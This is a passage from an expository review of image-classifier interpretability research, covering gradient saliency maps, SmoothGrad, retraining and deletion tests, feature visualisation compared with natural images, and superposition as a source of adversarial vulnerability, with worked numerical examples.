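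The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, but they differ on whether the part of the gradient that smoothing discards belongs to the network. In the rippling example it does, since an attacker can exploit that part. Whether discarding it is a mistake depends on which changes the map should predict. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Yeh and colleagues for any chosen distribution of changes to the image. The map that best predicts the effects of those changes on the score is a gradient smoothed according to that distribution. The raw gradient is best for tiny changes and a smoothed one for larger changes. If the rippling pixel rises by 0.1, SmoothGrad's prediction of 0.1 is nearly right, but if it rises by 0.0001, the prediction is too low by a factor of eleven.

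The smoothed network may also be quite different from the original. A σ of 15 per cent is about 38 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, whereas attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly change each pixel by at most 8. A standard network may not recognise images that noisy. The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. A pixel at 95 per cent of full brightness exceeds the maximum in 37 per cent of noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these impossible values and puts their share at up to 12.6 per cent. Smoothing does not fix saturation either. In the example of the levelled-off score, a σ of 0.15 raises the gradient only from 0.034 to 0.045.

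Smilkov's team reported that training a network on noisy images also sharpened its saliency maps, and that combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. Training on noisy images changes the network itself, so at least some of the noise in the maps must come from what the network learns rather than from how researchers compute the maps.

### Retraining on the most and least salient pixels

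Examples like these show that gradients can mislead, but not how often they do. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most gradient maps, namely that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their test, DiffROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute its gradient map for every image.
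2. Make a copy of the dataset that keeps only the k per cent of pixels with the largest gradients in each image and sets the rest to zero.
3. Make another copy that keeps only the k per cent with the smallest gradients.
4. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and test each on images masked in the same way.
5. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means the bright pixels carry more usable information about the class than the dark ones. A random ranking would give zero on average. Shah's team tested k from 5 to 100 per cent and averaged five runs for each value. They compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones on four datasets, including ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. The MLP in the table below is a simple network without convolutions.

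| Dataset | Type of network | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | MLP | No better than a random ranking at most values of k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Largely positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Largely positive |

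On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a new network learned more from the pixels that the standard network's saliency map ranked lowest than from those it ranked highest, so the maps did worse than chance at finding the informative pixels. For robust networks, the maps ranked pixels better as the attacks used in training grew stronger.

DiffROAR measures which pixels make information available to a new network, but the original network may not rely on the same information. The shape of the mask may also help the new network. If the brightest pixels in a robust network's map trace the outline of a dog, the outline could reveal the class even without the pixel values. Both problems make it uncertain how much better the robust maps are, but the standard maps still pointed to the wrong places for finding the informative parts of a photograph.

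### Gradients in uninformative regions

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset that let them test the assumption where they knew the right answer. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern in every image, so it carries no information about the class. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

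Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. Blanking the square pattern changed almost none of their answers, so neither kind of network relied on it. But the standard networks' gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the square pattern. The robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

Shah's team proposed an explanation they called *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The standard networks' maps now marked the digit but not the square pattern, as the explanation predicts.

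They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting. Each input has d blocks. A signal that gives the class appears in one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, and the other blocks contain only weak noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient has equal size in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. In an experiment with ten single-number blocks, a standard network with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved this way. When a network was trained against changes of up to 0.35 per number, its gradient highlighted only the block that held the signal.

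A small calculation shows why robust training could have this effect. Suppose an input has five numbers, one of which is the signal, +1 or −1, while the other four are 0. A classifier that adds up the five numbers always gets the signal's sign right, and its gradient is 1 at every position. An attacker who shifts each number by 0.35 can change a sum of 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which reverses the answer. A second classifier moves each number 0.5 closer to 0, stopping at 0, before adding them up. It is also always right without an attack, but the same attack leaves a score of 0.15, so its answer doesn't change. Its gradient is 1 at the position of the signal and 0 at the other four.

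The extra brightness on the first classifier's map is a third kind of noise, after z and the faint pixels. The empty positions do not affect the answer for this image, but they are still useful directions because a signal in any of them would determine the answer for another image. The map accurately shows where the classifier would respond to a signal, and misleads only someone who wants to know where the signal is. Robust training also gives a clean map here without discarding any predictive feature, so a clean map is not evidence that training has removed something useful.

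### Why robust networks have clearer maps

*SAM* (2020) found that the raw gradients of robust classifiers showed recognisable structure, such as the outline of a goblet, and changed much less than those of ordinary classifiers when the researchers added noise to the image. Leakage may partly explain this, but there are also more general accounts.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from geometry. They defined a classifier's robustness at an image x as the distance to the nearest image that it classifies differently. For a linear classifier with two classes, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values with no constant term, this distance is

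|⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|

where g is the gradient, ⟨x, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and δ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann's team called the left-hand side the *alignment*. The length of the image is fixed, so the classifier can be more robust at that image only if its gradient points more nearly along the image. The map then has to look more like the picture.

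The required resemblance can be slight. For an image of length 100, a boundary at a distance of 1 corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, and a boundary at a distance of 5 to 87.1 degrees. But two random directions in 150,000 dimensions typically differ from a right angle by only about 0.15 degrees, so even the 2.9-degree difference in the second case is substantial.

In a deep network the two quantities can diverge, because the network is not linear and its neurons add constants to their weighted sums. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with penalties of different strengths on the squared length of the loss gradient, then attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, robustness at an image had no visible correlation with the alignment between that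 image and its map, so a clear map for one photograph does not indicate that the network is robust at that photograph.

Alignment also measures only how closely a map resembles its image, so a copy of the image would have the maximum alignment without explaining anything about the classifier. Etmann's team warned against equating alignment with interpretability. They noted that a network classifying MNIST digits may respond to the absence of a stroke in a black region, which the alignment formula largely ignores.

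Srinivas and colleagues offer an account that depends on the data as well as the geometry. It uses the idea of the *data manifold*, the set of images that could plausibly occur, seen as a thin surface in the space of all pixel arrays. At any image, a change can go along this surface, towards other plausible images, or away from it. They measured how much of a network's response to random noise comes from the part that points away from the surface:

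E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

Here u is the noise and u_off is its off-manifold part. They proved that for very small noise this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A network that responds little to implausible changes therefore has a gradient made up of plausible ones. In the 10,000-pixel example, z is the only direction in which natural images never vary, and it accounts for 99.99 per cent of the gradient's squared length.

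Srinivas's team then considered the best possible classifier, one that outputs the exact probability of every class. They divided an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. They proved that this classifier's gradient lies entirely within the signal, and proposed that a saliency map looks clear to people when it also lies entirely within the signal.

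They argue that robust training leads in this direction because a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can lose sensitivity off the manifold without getting worse on natural images. A penalty on the gradient applies equally to all directions, so training removes the off-manifold sensitivity first.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks trained by several methods, including adversarial training and randomised smoothing. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, gave them an estimate of the manifold. As a stand-in for the ideal gradient they used a diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which an image would become more probable. Increasing the strength of robust training took the networks through three regimes:

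| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Grainy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | About the same | High | Clearest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Less clear again |

The middle regime supports the view that much of the grain is an obstacle, since the maps became clearer while accuracy stayed high. If the grain had consisted mainly of features the networks needed, accuracy should have fallen. But a network may have replaced the lost features with others that predict equally well, and then the clearer map would not show what the standard network had used. Networks in the excessive regime clearly lost features they needed.

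The measurement is also uncertain because the autoencoder may fail to reconstruct a faint but predictive texture, which would then count as off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training has this effect. They also note that some datasets have no distractor. When a dataset has many varied classes, even the background may help identify the class, in which case the best possible classifier's map would mark the whole image.

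### Whether a clearer map is more faithful

A saliency map can be clear and have little to do with what the network learned. One way to test a map's faithfulness is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones, since a faithful map should then change completely. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes methods that reduce noise by adding noise from those that alter backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is of the second kind because it sets negative values to zero at every layer of the backward pass. It produces crisp maps but, according to Sarpong and Commey, fails the random-weights test. They report that the raw gradient and SmoothGrad pass, though passing is only a minimum requirement for faithfulness.

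Maps from robust networks don't have that defect, since they are ordinary gradients. Work by Shah's team also suggests that sensitivity is a better guide to what a network relies on when the network is robust than when it is standard. This partly supports the claim by Ilyas and his co-authors that changing a network's training can make its explanations both readable and faithful.

But such a map explains only the robust network. In the five-position example, the robust classifier's clean map suggests that changes to the empty positions have no effect, which is true of that classifier as long as each change is smaller than 0.5. In the standard classifier, which adds up all the numbers, setting the four empty positions to −0.3 reduces the score from 1 to −0.2 and reverses the answer. Someone who used the clean map to audit the standard classifier would miss this weakness, even though the two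 classifiers agree on every natural input.

### The dispute over deleting pixels

A more direct test of a map is to delete or add pixels in an image and record the original network's score. A deletion curve tracks the score as pixels are removed, starting with the brightest on the map, and should fall quickly if the map is good. An insertion curve tracks the score as the same pixels are added to a blurred image, and should rise quickly if the map is good.

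These tests examine which pixels a network relies on, but they create images unlike any in its training set. The network may misclassify a photograph full of black dots because of the dots themselves, even if the pixels they replaced were unimportant. Retraining, as in DiffROAR, puts masked images in the training set, but the test then examines a new network rather than the original.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the problem with a network whose weights they set by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common of those colours, so the team knew exactly which pixels mattered. One version ignores all other colours. In the other, unfamiliar colours activate extra channels with random connections, much as strange inputs might disturb a trained network. The team ranked explanation methods by how well they found the pixels that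 mattered, then compared this ranking with those from insertion and deletion tests. The rank correlation was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion when the network ignored unfamiliar colours, and 0.02 and 0.47 when it reacted to them. A trained network may react differently, but the insertion test was a weak guide even when the network ignored unfamiliar colours.

If a network gives the same answer after part of an image is deleted, the result is easier to interpret than if the answer changes, because the strangeness of the edited image evidently did not affect the answer. The answers stayed the same when the square patterns in BlockMNIST were blanked, which is good evidence that the networks did not need those patterns. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret when the deleted part is redundant, as with the faint pixels.

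In August 2026, Lei You's *DECAF* proposed separating a network's response into parts instead of recording only its size. The method compares two complete images, such as a photograph and a copy with a different background. A program reveals both step by step, starting from the same blurred image, and records the difference between their scores at each step. If the complete images have clearly different scores, the method counts earlier differences in the same direction as *evidence* and those in the opposite direction as *contradiction*. If the final scores are nearly equal, any difference along the way counts as *fragility*. The three parts add up to the total response.

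You applied this to ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with interchangeable backgrounds, and changed only how the images were revealed. Uncovering each image patch by patch, instead of sharpening the whole image at once, raised the total response by about 80 per cent. Evidence hardly changed, but fragility more than quadrupled. The networks' rankings by total response also differed greatly between the two procedures, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 in two comparisons, whereas the correlations for evidence were 0.86 and 0.77. A deletion test also uses many incomplete images, so the drop in score may depend heavily on how the researcher removes the pixels.

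Among pairs of images with nearly equal final scores, those with high fragility were also more likely to get a different prediction under separate distortions of the background. But Lei You cautions that fragility alone doesn't show that the incomplete images lay off the manifold, because a network's prediction may also be unstable when an image is close to a decision boundary.

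## Feature visualisations tested against natural images

Researchers can test a saliency map by editing the image it explains. Feature visualisation makes a broader claim, namely that an image optimised under a suitable prior shows what makes a unit respond to natural images in general. This combines three simpler claims:

1. The image activates the unit strongly.
2. It does so through the same internal path as natural images, producing similar activations in the layers before the unit.
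3. People who have seen the image can predict how the unit will respond to new photographs.

The search itself aims only at strong activation. Nothing in it ensures a natural path or useful predictions, so these need separate tests.

### Activation beyond the natural range

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, including its priors, to make images for InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). These images activated the network's channels about ten times as strongly as photographs chosen for high activation. A visualisation therefore shows how a unit behaves far outside its usual range, and it may leave out features that activate the unit less strongly but occur often in photographs.

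The team also tried stopping the search as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images had little colour contrast and showed almost nothing meaningful. So even with priors, the search reached natural levels of activation before it produced anything people could recognise. This is some evidence against the barrier view, although the recognisable content may have been too faint to see.

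In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap between the activations produced by visualisations and photographs in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in a standard one. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the visualisation.

Work on newer architectures has extended the method but has not settled whether networks process the resulting images along the same paths as natural images. In 2025, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* applied a Fourier method with random transformations to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer with about 86 million weights. All four networks produced red and black spots for the ladybird class, but the transformer's images were more diffuse. The researchers attributed this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. However,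 they judged the images by eye, and Fel and his co-authors had already found that the Fourier method worked poorly on a vision transformer, so the diffuseness may come from the method rather than the network.

### Comparing the internal paths

Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified InceptionV1 internally processes visualisations and photographs. They visualised units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so they knew which photographs each unit should respond to. A good visualisation of the cat unit should contain some features common to cat photographs, such as paws, and should therefore activate some of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

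For each layer, the team calculated the rank correlation between the activations produced by two images. This is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They compared photographs of the same class (r_same), photographs of different classes (r_diff), and photographs with visualisations of the same class (r_vis). They then rescaled the last figure:

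similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Suppose the three correlations in some layer are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21. The similarity is then (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1. The similarity is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest has 802,816 activations. The team estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years of computing, so they sampled ten classes and made ten visualisations of each. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

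Geirhos's team concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They accepted that a visualisation might reasonably differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But they argued that the two should match in the middle and later layers, which Olah's team had described as responding to object parts and more complex concepts.

The comparison is good evidence that visualisations produce unusual activations, but one reason to be careful about calling this a different path is that the correlation depends on position. The 802,816 activations come from 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions. A picture covered in cat eyes could therefore score poorly even if the eyes activated the right channels, because a photograph has eyes in only one or two places. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, so the baseline partly accounts for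 this.

The other reason is that the correlation counts every activation equally, whether or not it affects the unit under study. Suppose a layer has 100 channels and the unit uses only one of them. A visualisation could match photographs on that channel and differ on the other 99, and the correlation would be near zero although the unit was responding to the same thing. If the visualisation instead matched on the 99 and differed on the one the unit uses, the correlation would be high although the unit was responding to something different. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to trace which activations drive the unit.

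The team also checked whether the visualisations scored badly only because they were unlike the training data. They recalculated the baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer set with the same classes, and NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within each collection were still much more similar to one another than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs. This makes a mild shift in the data an unlikely explanation. But the control compared unusual photographs with one another rather than with ordinary ones, so it does not directly measure how much unfamiliarity lowers the similarity.

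High similarity would not prove that a visualisation is correct either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. They also showed that someone can alter a network, even an adversarially trained one, so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

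### What the maximum reveals about a unit

Geirhos's team then asked whether a better search could make visualisations reliable. They treated a unit as a function f that maps an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 to an activation between 0 and 1. They assumed an ideal visualisation method that finds the images with the lowest and highest activation and reports both activations. The viewer then uses some rule to guess f(x) for any other image x.

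The viewer can always guess the midpoint between the two activations, which is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The main theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the viewer knows only that f is a neural network. For any rule and any f, there is another network with the same visualisation for which the rule's largest error is at least this large. A second theorem is that the viewer cannot even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless f is constant.

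For example, suppose two units each take a single pixel, x, as input. Unit A's activation rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.01 at x = 0.5, then to 1 at x = 1. Unit B's rises from 0 to 0.99 and then to 1 over the same intervals. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical, even though at x = 0.5 unit A is almost off and unit B is almost fully on.

Knowing more about the unit sometimes helps:

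| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer always tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network | No |
| It is piecewise linear | No |
| It never falls as pixel values rise, or never rises | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Only if the rate is low enough |
| It is linear in several pixels | No |
| It is linear in one pixel | Yes, and the viewer can calculate f(x) exactly |

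A limit on the rate of change makes a network harder to attack, so it is relevant to robust networks. If the one-pixel unit's activation can rise at most as fast as x, it can get from 0 to 1 only along a straight line, and the visualisation determines it completely. If it can rise twice as fast, both A and B are possible. Robust training may therefore make visualisations more informative, but only if the limit is strict compared with how much the activation varies.

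The result for linear units depends on the search having no limit except the valid range of pixel values. Consider these two units:

f₁ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)

f₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Both f₁ and f₂ are highest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and lowest when the values are swapped, but when both pixels are 1, f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1. If the search instead starts from mid-grey and is limited to changes with a small L2 length, it mostly changes x₁ for the first unit and x₂ for the second, so the images show how the units differ. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularising the search could make linear units predictable in this way. A constraint can therefore add information to a visualisation as well as remove it, although this example is only weak evidence about deep networks, which are far from linear.

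The team looked for a similar effect in 84 units of InceptionV1. They started the search from photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. Units with smaller angles at the start of the search tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. A broader measure, the distance of the whole search path from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability. The team called the evidence preliminary.

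The theorems concern the worst case, requiring correct predictions for every possible array of pixels, including those nobody would ever photograph. They also assume that the viewer knows nothing about how training usually shapes a network. They rule out a general guarantee, but visualisations may still work well for most trained units and most photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but they do not establish how often it does.

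### How well people predict a unit's response

Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could predict which photographs activate a given channel of InceptionV1. Participants saw two photographs and had to say which one activated the channel strongly and which one activated it very little. As a guide, they were also shown either visualisations of the channel or other photographs that activated it most and least. In the main experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels, with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating examples for each.

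The participants were right 82 per cent of the time with visualisations and 92 per cent of the time with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing. A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of whom were not experts. In the same format as the first experiment, they were right 72 per cent of the time with visualisations and 91 per cent with photographs, a larger gap. With only one example image, the scores were 65 per cent for visualisations and 73 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than non-experts.

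The visualisations clearly contained useful information. But the task was easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, and the researchers describe the scores as an upper bound. The task may also favour photographs, because someone who sees nine photographs of dogs can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the channel responds to eyes, fur or lawns. Visualisation is supposed to help with this by separating what causes the activation from what merely appears alongside it.

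Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that advantage in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel, made two copies, and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. The 323 participants, recruited online, had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Each participant saw only one type of example, or none.

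| Examples shown | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Visualisations | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Participants were also right 66 to 67 per cent of the time when they saw visualisations combined with photographs, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Visualisations therefore helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave the right answer about 63 per cent of the time. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only slightly higher than the online participants.

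These results count against the claim that visualisations give people a special insight into causes, but they don't rule out that some visualisation could. A fixed square is a crude way to remove a feature, and both studies tested one visualisation method on one network. MACO images did help in the later study by Fel et al., which used a similar task with class scores.

The human results are compatible with the theorems. People can do better than chance on the units that training produces, even though they would misjudge other units with the same visualisations. But neither study can show whether priors hide non-robust features. If a channel responded partly to a texture that people can't perceive, they would miss it in the photographs too, and a low score could mean either that they missed the texture or that they found the task hard.

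### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) proposes a way to keep visualisations closer to natural images. The search starts from a photograph instead of noise and maximises

activation of the unit − λ · distance from the photograph

The method measures the distance between the activations that the altered image and the photograph produce in an early layer. Measuring the distance in pixels gave faint patterns spread over the whole image, and measuring it in a late layer gave distortions. At each step, the method averages over 16 random crops with added noise, applying the same crops to both images. With λ at zero, the result drifts towards an ordinary visualisation, and with a very large λ the photograph hardly changes. At intermediate values, the method exaggerates parts of the photograph that activate the unit.

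The researchers checked the results with a version of Geirhos's path comparison. On average across all layers, conventional visualisations were much less similar to photographs of the target class than those photographs were to one another. Accentuated images were more similar to the photographs than the photographs were to one another, so the researchers called them "supernatural".

An image can score above the natural level just by being more typical of its class than real photographs are. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to the class and an individual part of equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but an image with only the common part has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them.

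An image that starts as a photograph and is penalised for moving away from it also passes the test more easily. A photograph of an aeroplane with a faint adversarial pattern that raises its aeroplane score would probably pass too, since most of its activations would hardly change. The result shows that the method avoids the large departures found in ordinary visualisations, but it does not show that the unit responds to everything the method adds when it occurs in natural images.

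An accentuated image can also mislead people about the photograph it came from. When the team accentuated the school bus class in a photograph of an iguana, bus-like features appeared, although the iguana strongly inhibited that class. To prevent this mistake, they added a mask that shows changes only where a separate attribution method finds that the original photograph activates the unit. The explanation then also depends on the attribution method and is subject to the problems of saliency maps.

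The team tested people on difficult photographs, which strongly activated a unit but which the network represented differently from the unit's usual top examples. Participants chose which of two similar images would also activate the unit. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent with top photographs and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The researchers report a significant advantage for accentuation, but its lead over photographs is only 2.5 points and the standard error of each score is about 5 points. They acknowledge that, as with MACO, the constraint may rule out images that would expose a spurious feature.

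### Consequences for the two views

Geirhos and colleagues tested visualisations already made with Olah's priors. These images looked clean enough to interpret, but through most of the network they produced activations unlike those of photographs. This weakens the barrier view's assumption that removing adversarial noise leaves a picture of what the unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualisations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis, and always alongside other methods.

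The mismatch does not show that priors hide features either. Suppose a unit responds only to a visible pattern of spots, and its visualisation fills the whole image with spots in unusually strong colours. The visualisation may produce activations in earlier layers that differ greatly from those of any photograph, even though it omits nothing the unit relies on. To show that a prior has hidden a feature, researchers would need to find a pattern missing from the visualisation and show that removing it from photographs lowers the unit's activation.

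Comparing the paths of images made with and without priors would also help. If the noisy images made without priors produced activations closer to those of photographs, the priors would probably have removed something the network uses. If their activations were even further from those of photographs, that would support treating the noise as an obstacle.

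## Adversarial examples as interference between features that share neurons

The noise in an explanation could come from a direction that plays no part in classifying natural images, like z in the 10,000-pixel example, or from a pattern that predicts the class, like the faint pixels. Research on superposition suggests a third source. An adversarial pattern may make tiny changes to hundreds of features the network uses for other purposes, and the side effects may add up in one place.

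### How features share a layer

A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their inner product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a layer can store far more features than it has neurons with only small overlaps between them.

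The cost is *interference*, the effect of one feature on the reading of another. If the activations are a sum of feature directions, reading them along the direction of feature j gives

xⱼ + Σ xᵢ · (overlap of i and j)

where xⱼ is the strength of feature j and the sum is over all the other features. Interference does little harm when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is zero for most inputs. Elhage's team trained a small network to squeeze five features through two neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon.

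A network can read two features even if they push the same neuron in opposite directions. Suppose the neuron's value is a − b, where a and b are features that are never negative. Setting negative values to zero recovers a whenever b is absent, and doing the same to b − a recovers b whenever a is absent. If each feature is present in 1 per cent of images, independently of the other, this method fails only when both are present, which happens in 0.01 per cent of images. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a linear readout would leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained in such a case. They therefore say that features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a decoder of some stated kind can still recover each one. Finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things is not enough to show superposition,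 because a network can also produce such neurons by rotating features that don't overlap.

### A thousand small nudges

Consider a layer with 400 neurons. Two random directions in 400 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√400, or 0.05. Suppose that 1,000 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. An attacker raises the features with positive overlaps by 0.02 and lowers those with negative overlaps by 0.02. The target's reading then rises by

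1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.0

although the target feature itself has not changed. Raising the target feature by 0.02 would raise its reading by only 0.02.

Natural images rarely line up the features this way. If ten of the 1,000 features are present at strength 1 and the signs of their overlaps are random, the interference is typically about √10 × 0.05 = 0.16. The network can subtract 0.5 from the reading and set negative results to zero, which blocks nearly all of this interference but lets through a target of strength 1. The attack's interference of 1.0 also gets through. Random nudges of the same size would not, because they typically move the reading by only √1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.03.

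How much the overlaps help the attacker depends on how the changes are limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.02, the attacker can move the reading by 1.02, which is 51 times as far as without overlaps. If the limit applies to the L2 norm of all the changes together, the best attack moves the reading only √(1 + 1,000 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.9 times as far as without overlaps.

The example also assumes that an attacker can nudge all 1,000 features at will. In an image classifier, the attacker controls only the pixels, and the layer's activations have to move by at least 1.0 for the reading to rise by 1.0. The network must therefore amplify a faint change in the pixels into a large change in the activations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the effect builds up from layer to layer, because interference in one layer creates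 unwanted activations that become inputs to the next.

In the example, the target's reading is sensitive to the 1,000 features but doesn't rely on them, since on natural images they only add noise to it. They resemble z in this, except that the network needs them for other answers. Unlike the faint pixels, they don't have to predict the target. An unrestrained feature visualisation of the target might contain traces of fur, brickwork and hundreds of other things, which together would look like noise. Gorton and Lewis explain the noisy look of adversarial perturbations this way.

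If this account is right, each view is partly correct about the noise. The traces are not what the target detects, so they obstruct anyone who wants to know what it detects. But they belong to features that the network uses, and they show which of those features share space with the target, information that a prior hides when it removes the traces.

### Changing the amount of superposition

In 2022, Elhage's team found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition set in. The increase closely followed the number of features per dimension.

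Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger attack. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. The features were always present in some networks' training data and present as little as 10 per cent of the time in others'. They then changed each input by up to 10 per cent of the average input length to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable.

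In one clear exception, vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis did not explain the dip, but it probably occurred because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few side effects to add up. This suggests that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

Changing the sparsity also changes the networks' test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it, because an attacker has fewer active neurons to use when fewer features are present.

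In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a task with an exact rule for the correct answer. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the input into m numbers and computes the class scores from those. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct answer.

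In the main version the network is linear, so the team could calculate the best attack. To raise class t above class s, the attacker should change the input in proportion to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Each piece of evidence therefore changes according to how far its own class overlaps with the difference between the two. Projected gradient descent found attacks in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions scored 0.

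This match is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which projected gradient descent follows. The formula and projected gradient descent would therefore agree even in a network without superposition.

Removing the superposition gave better evidence. When m equaled k, the network put the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When the team kept m fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes left the evidence for that class unchanged.

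Stevinson and his co-authors conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their experiments support this for networks of this kind, but do not show how much of an ordinary image classifier's vulnerability comes from interference.

### Why attacks carry over to other networks

Interference could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, the same side effects add up in both. This holds even if one arrangement is a rotated version of the other, because rotation doesn't change how much the features overlap.

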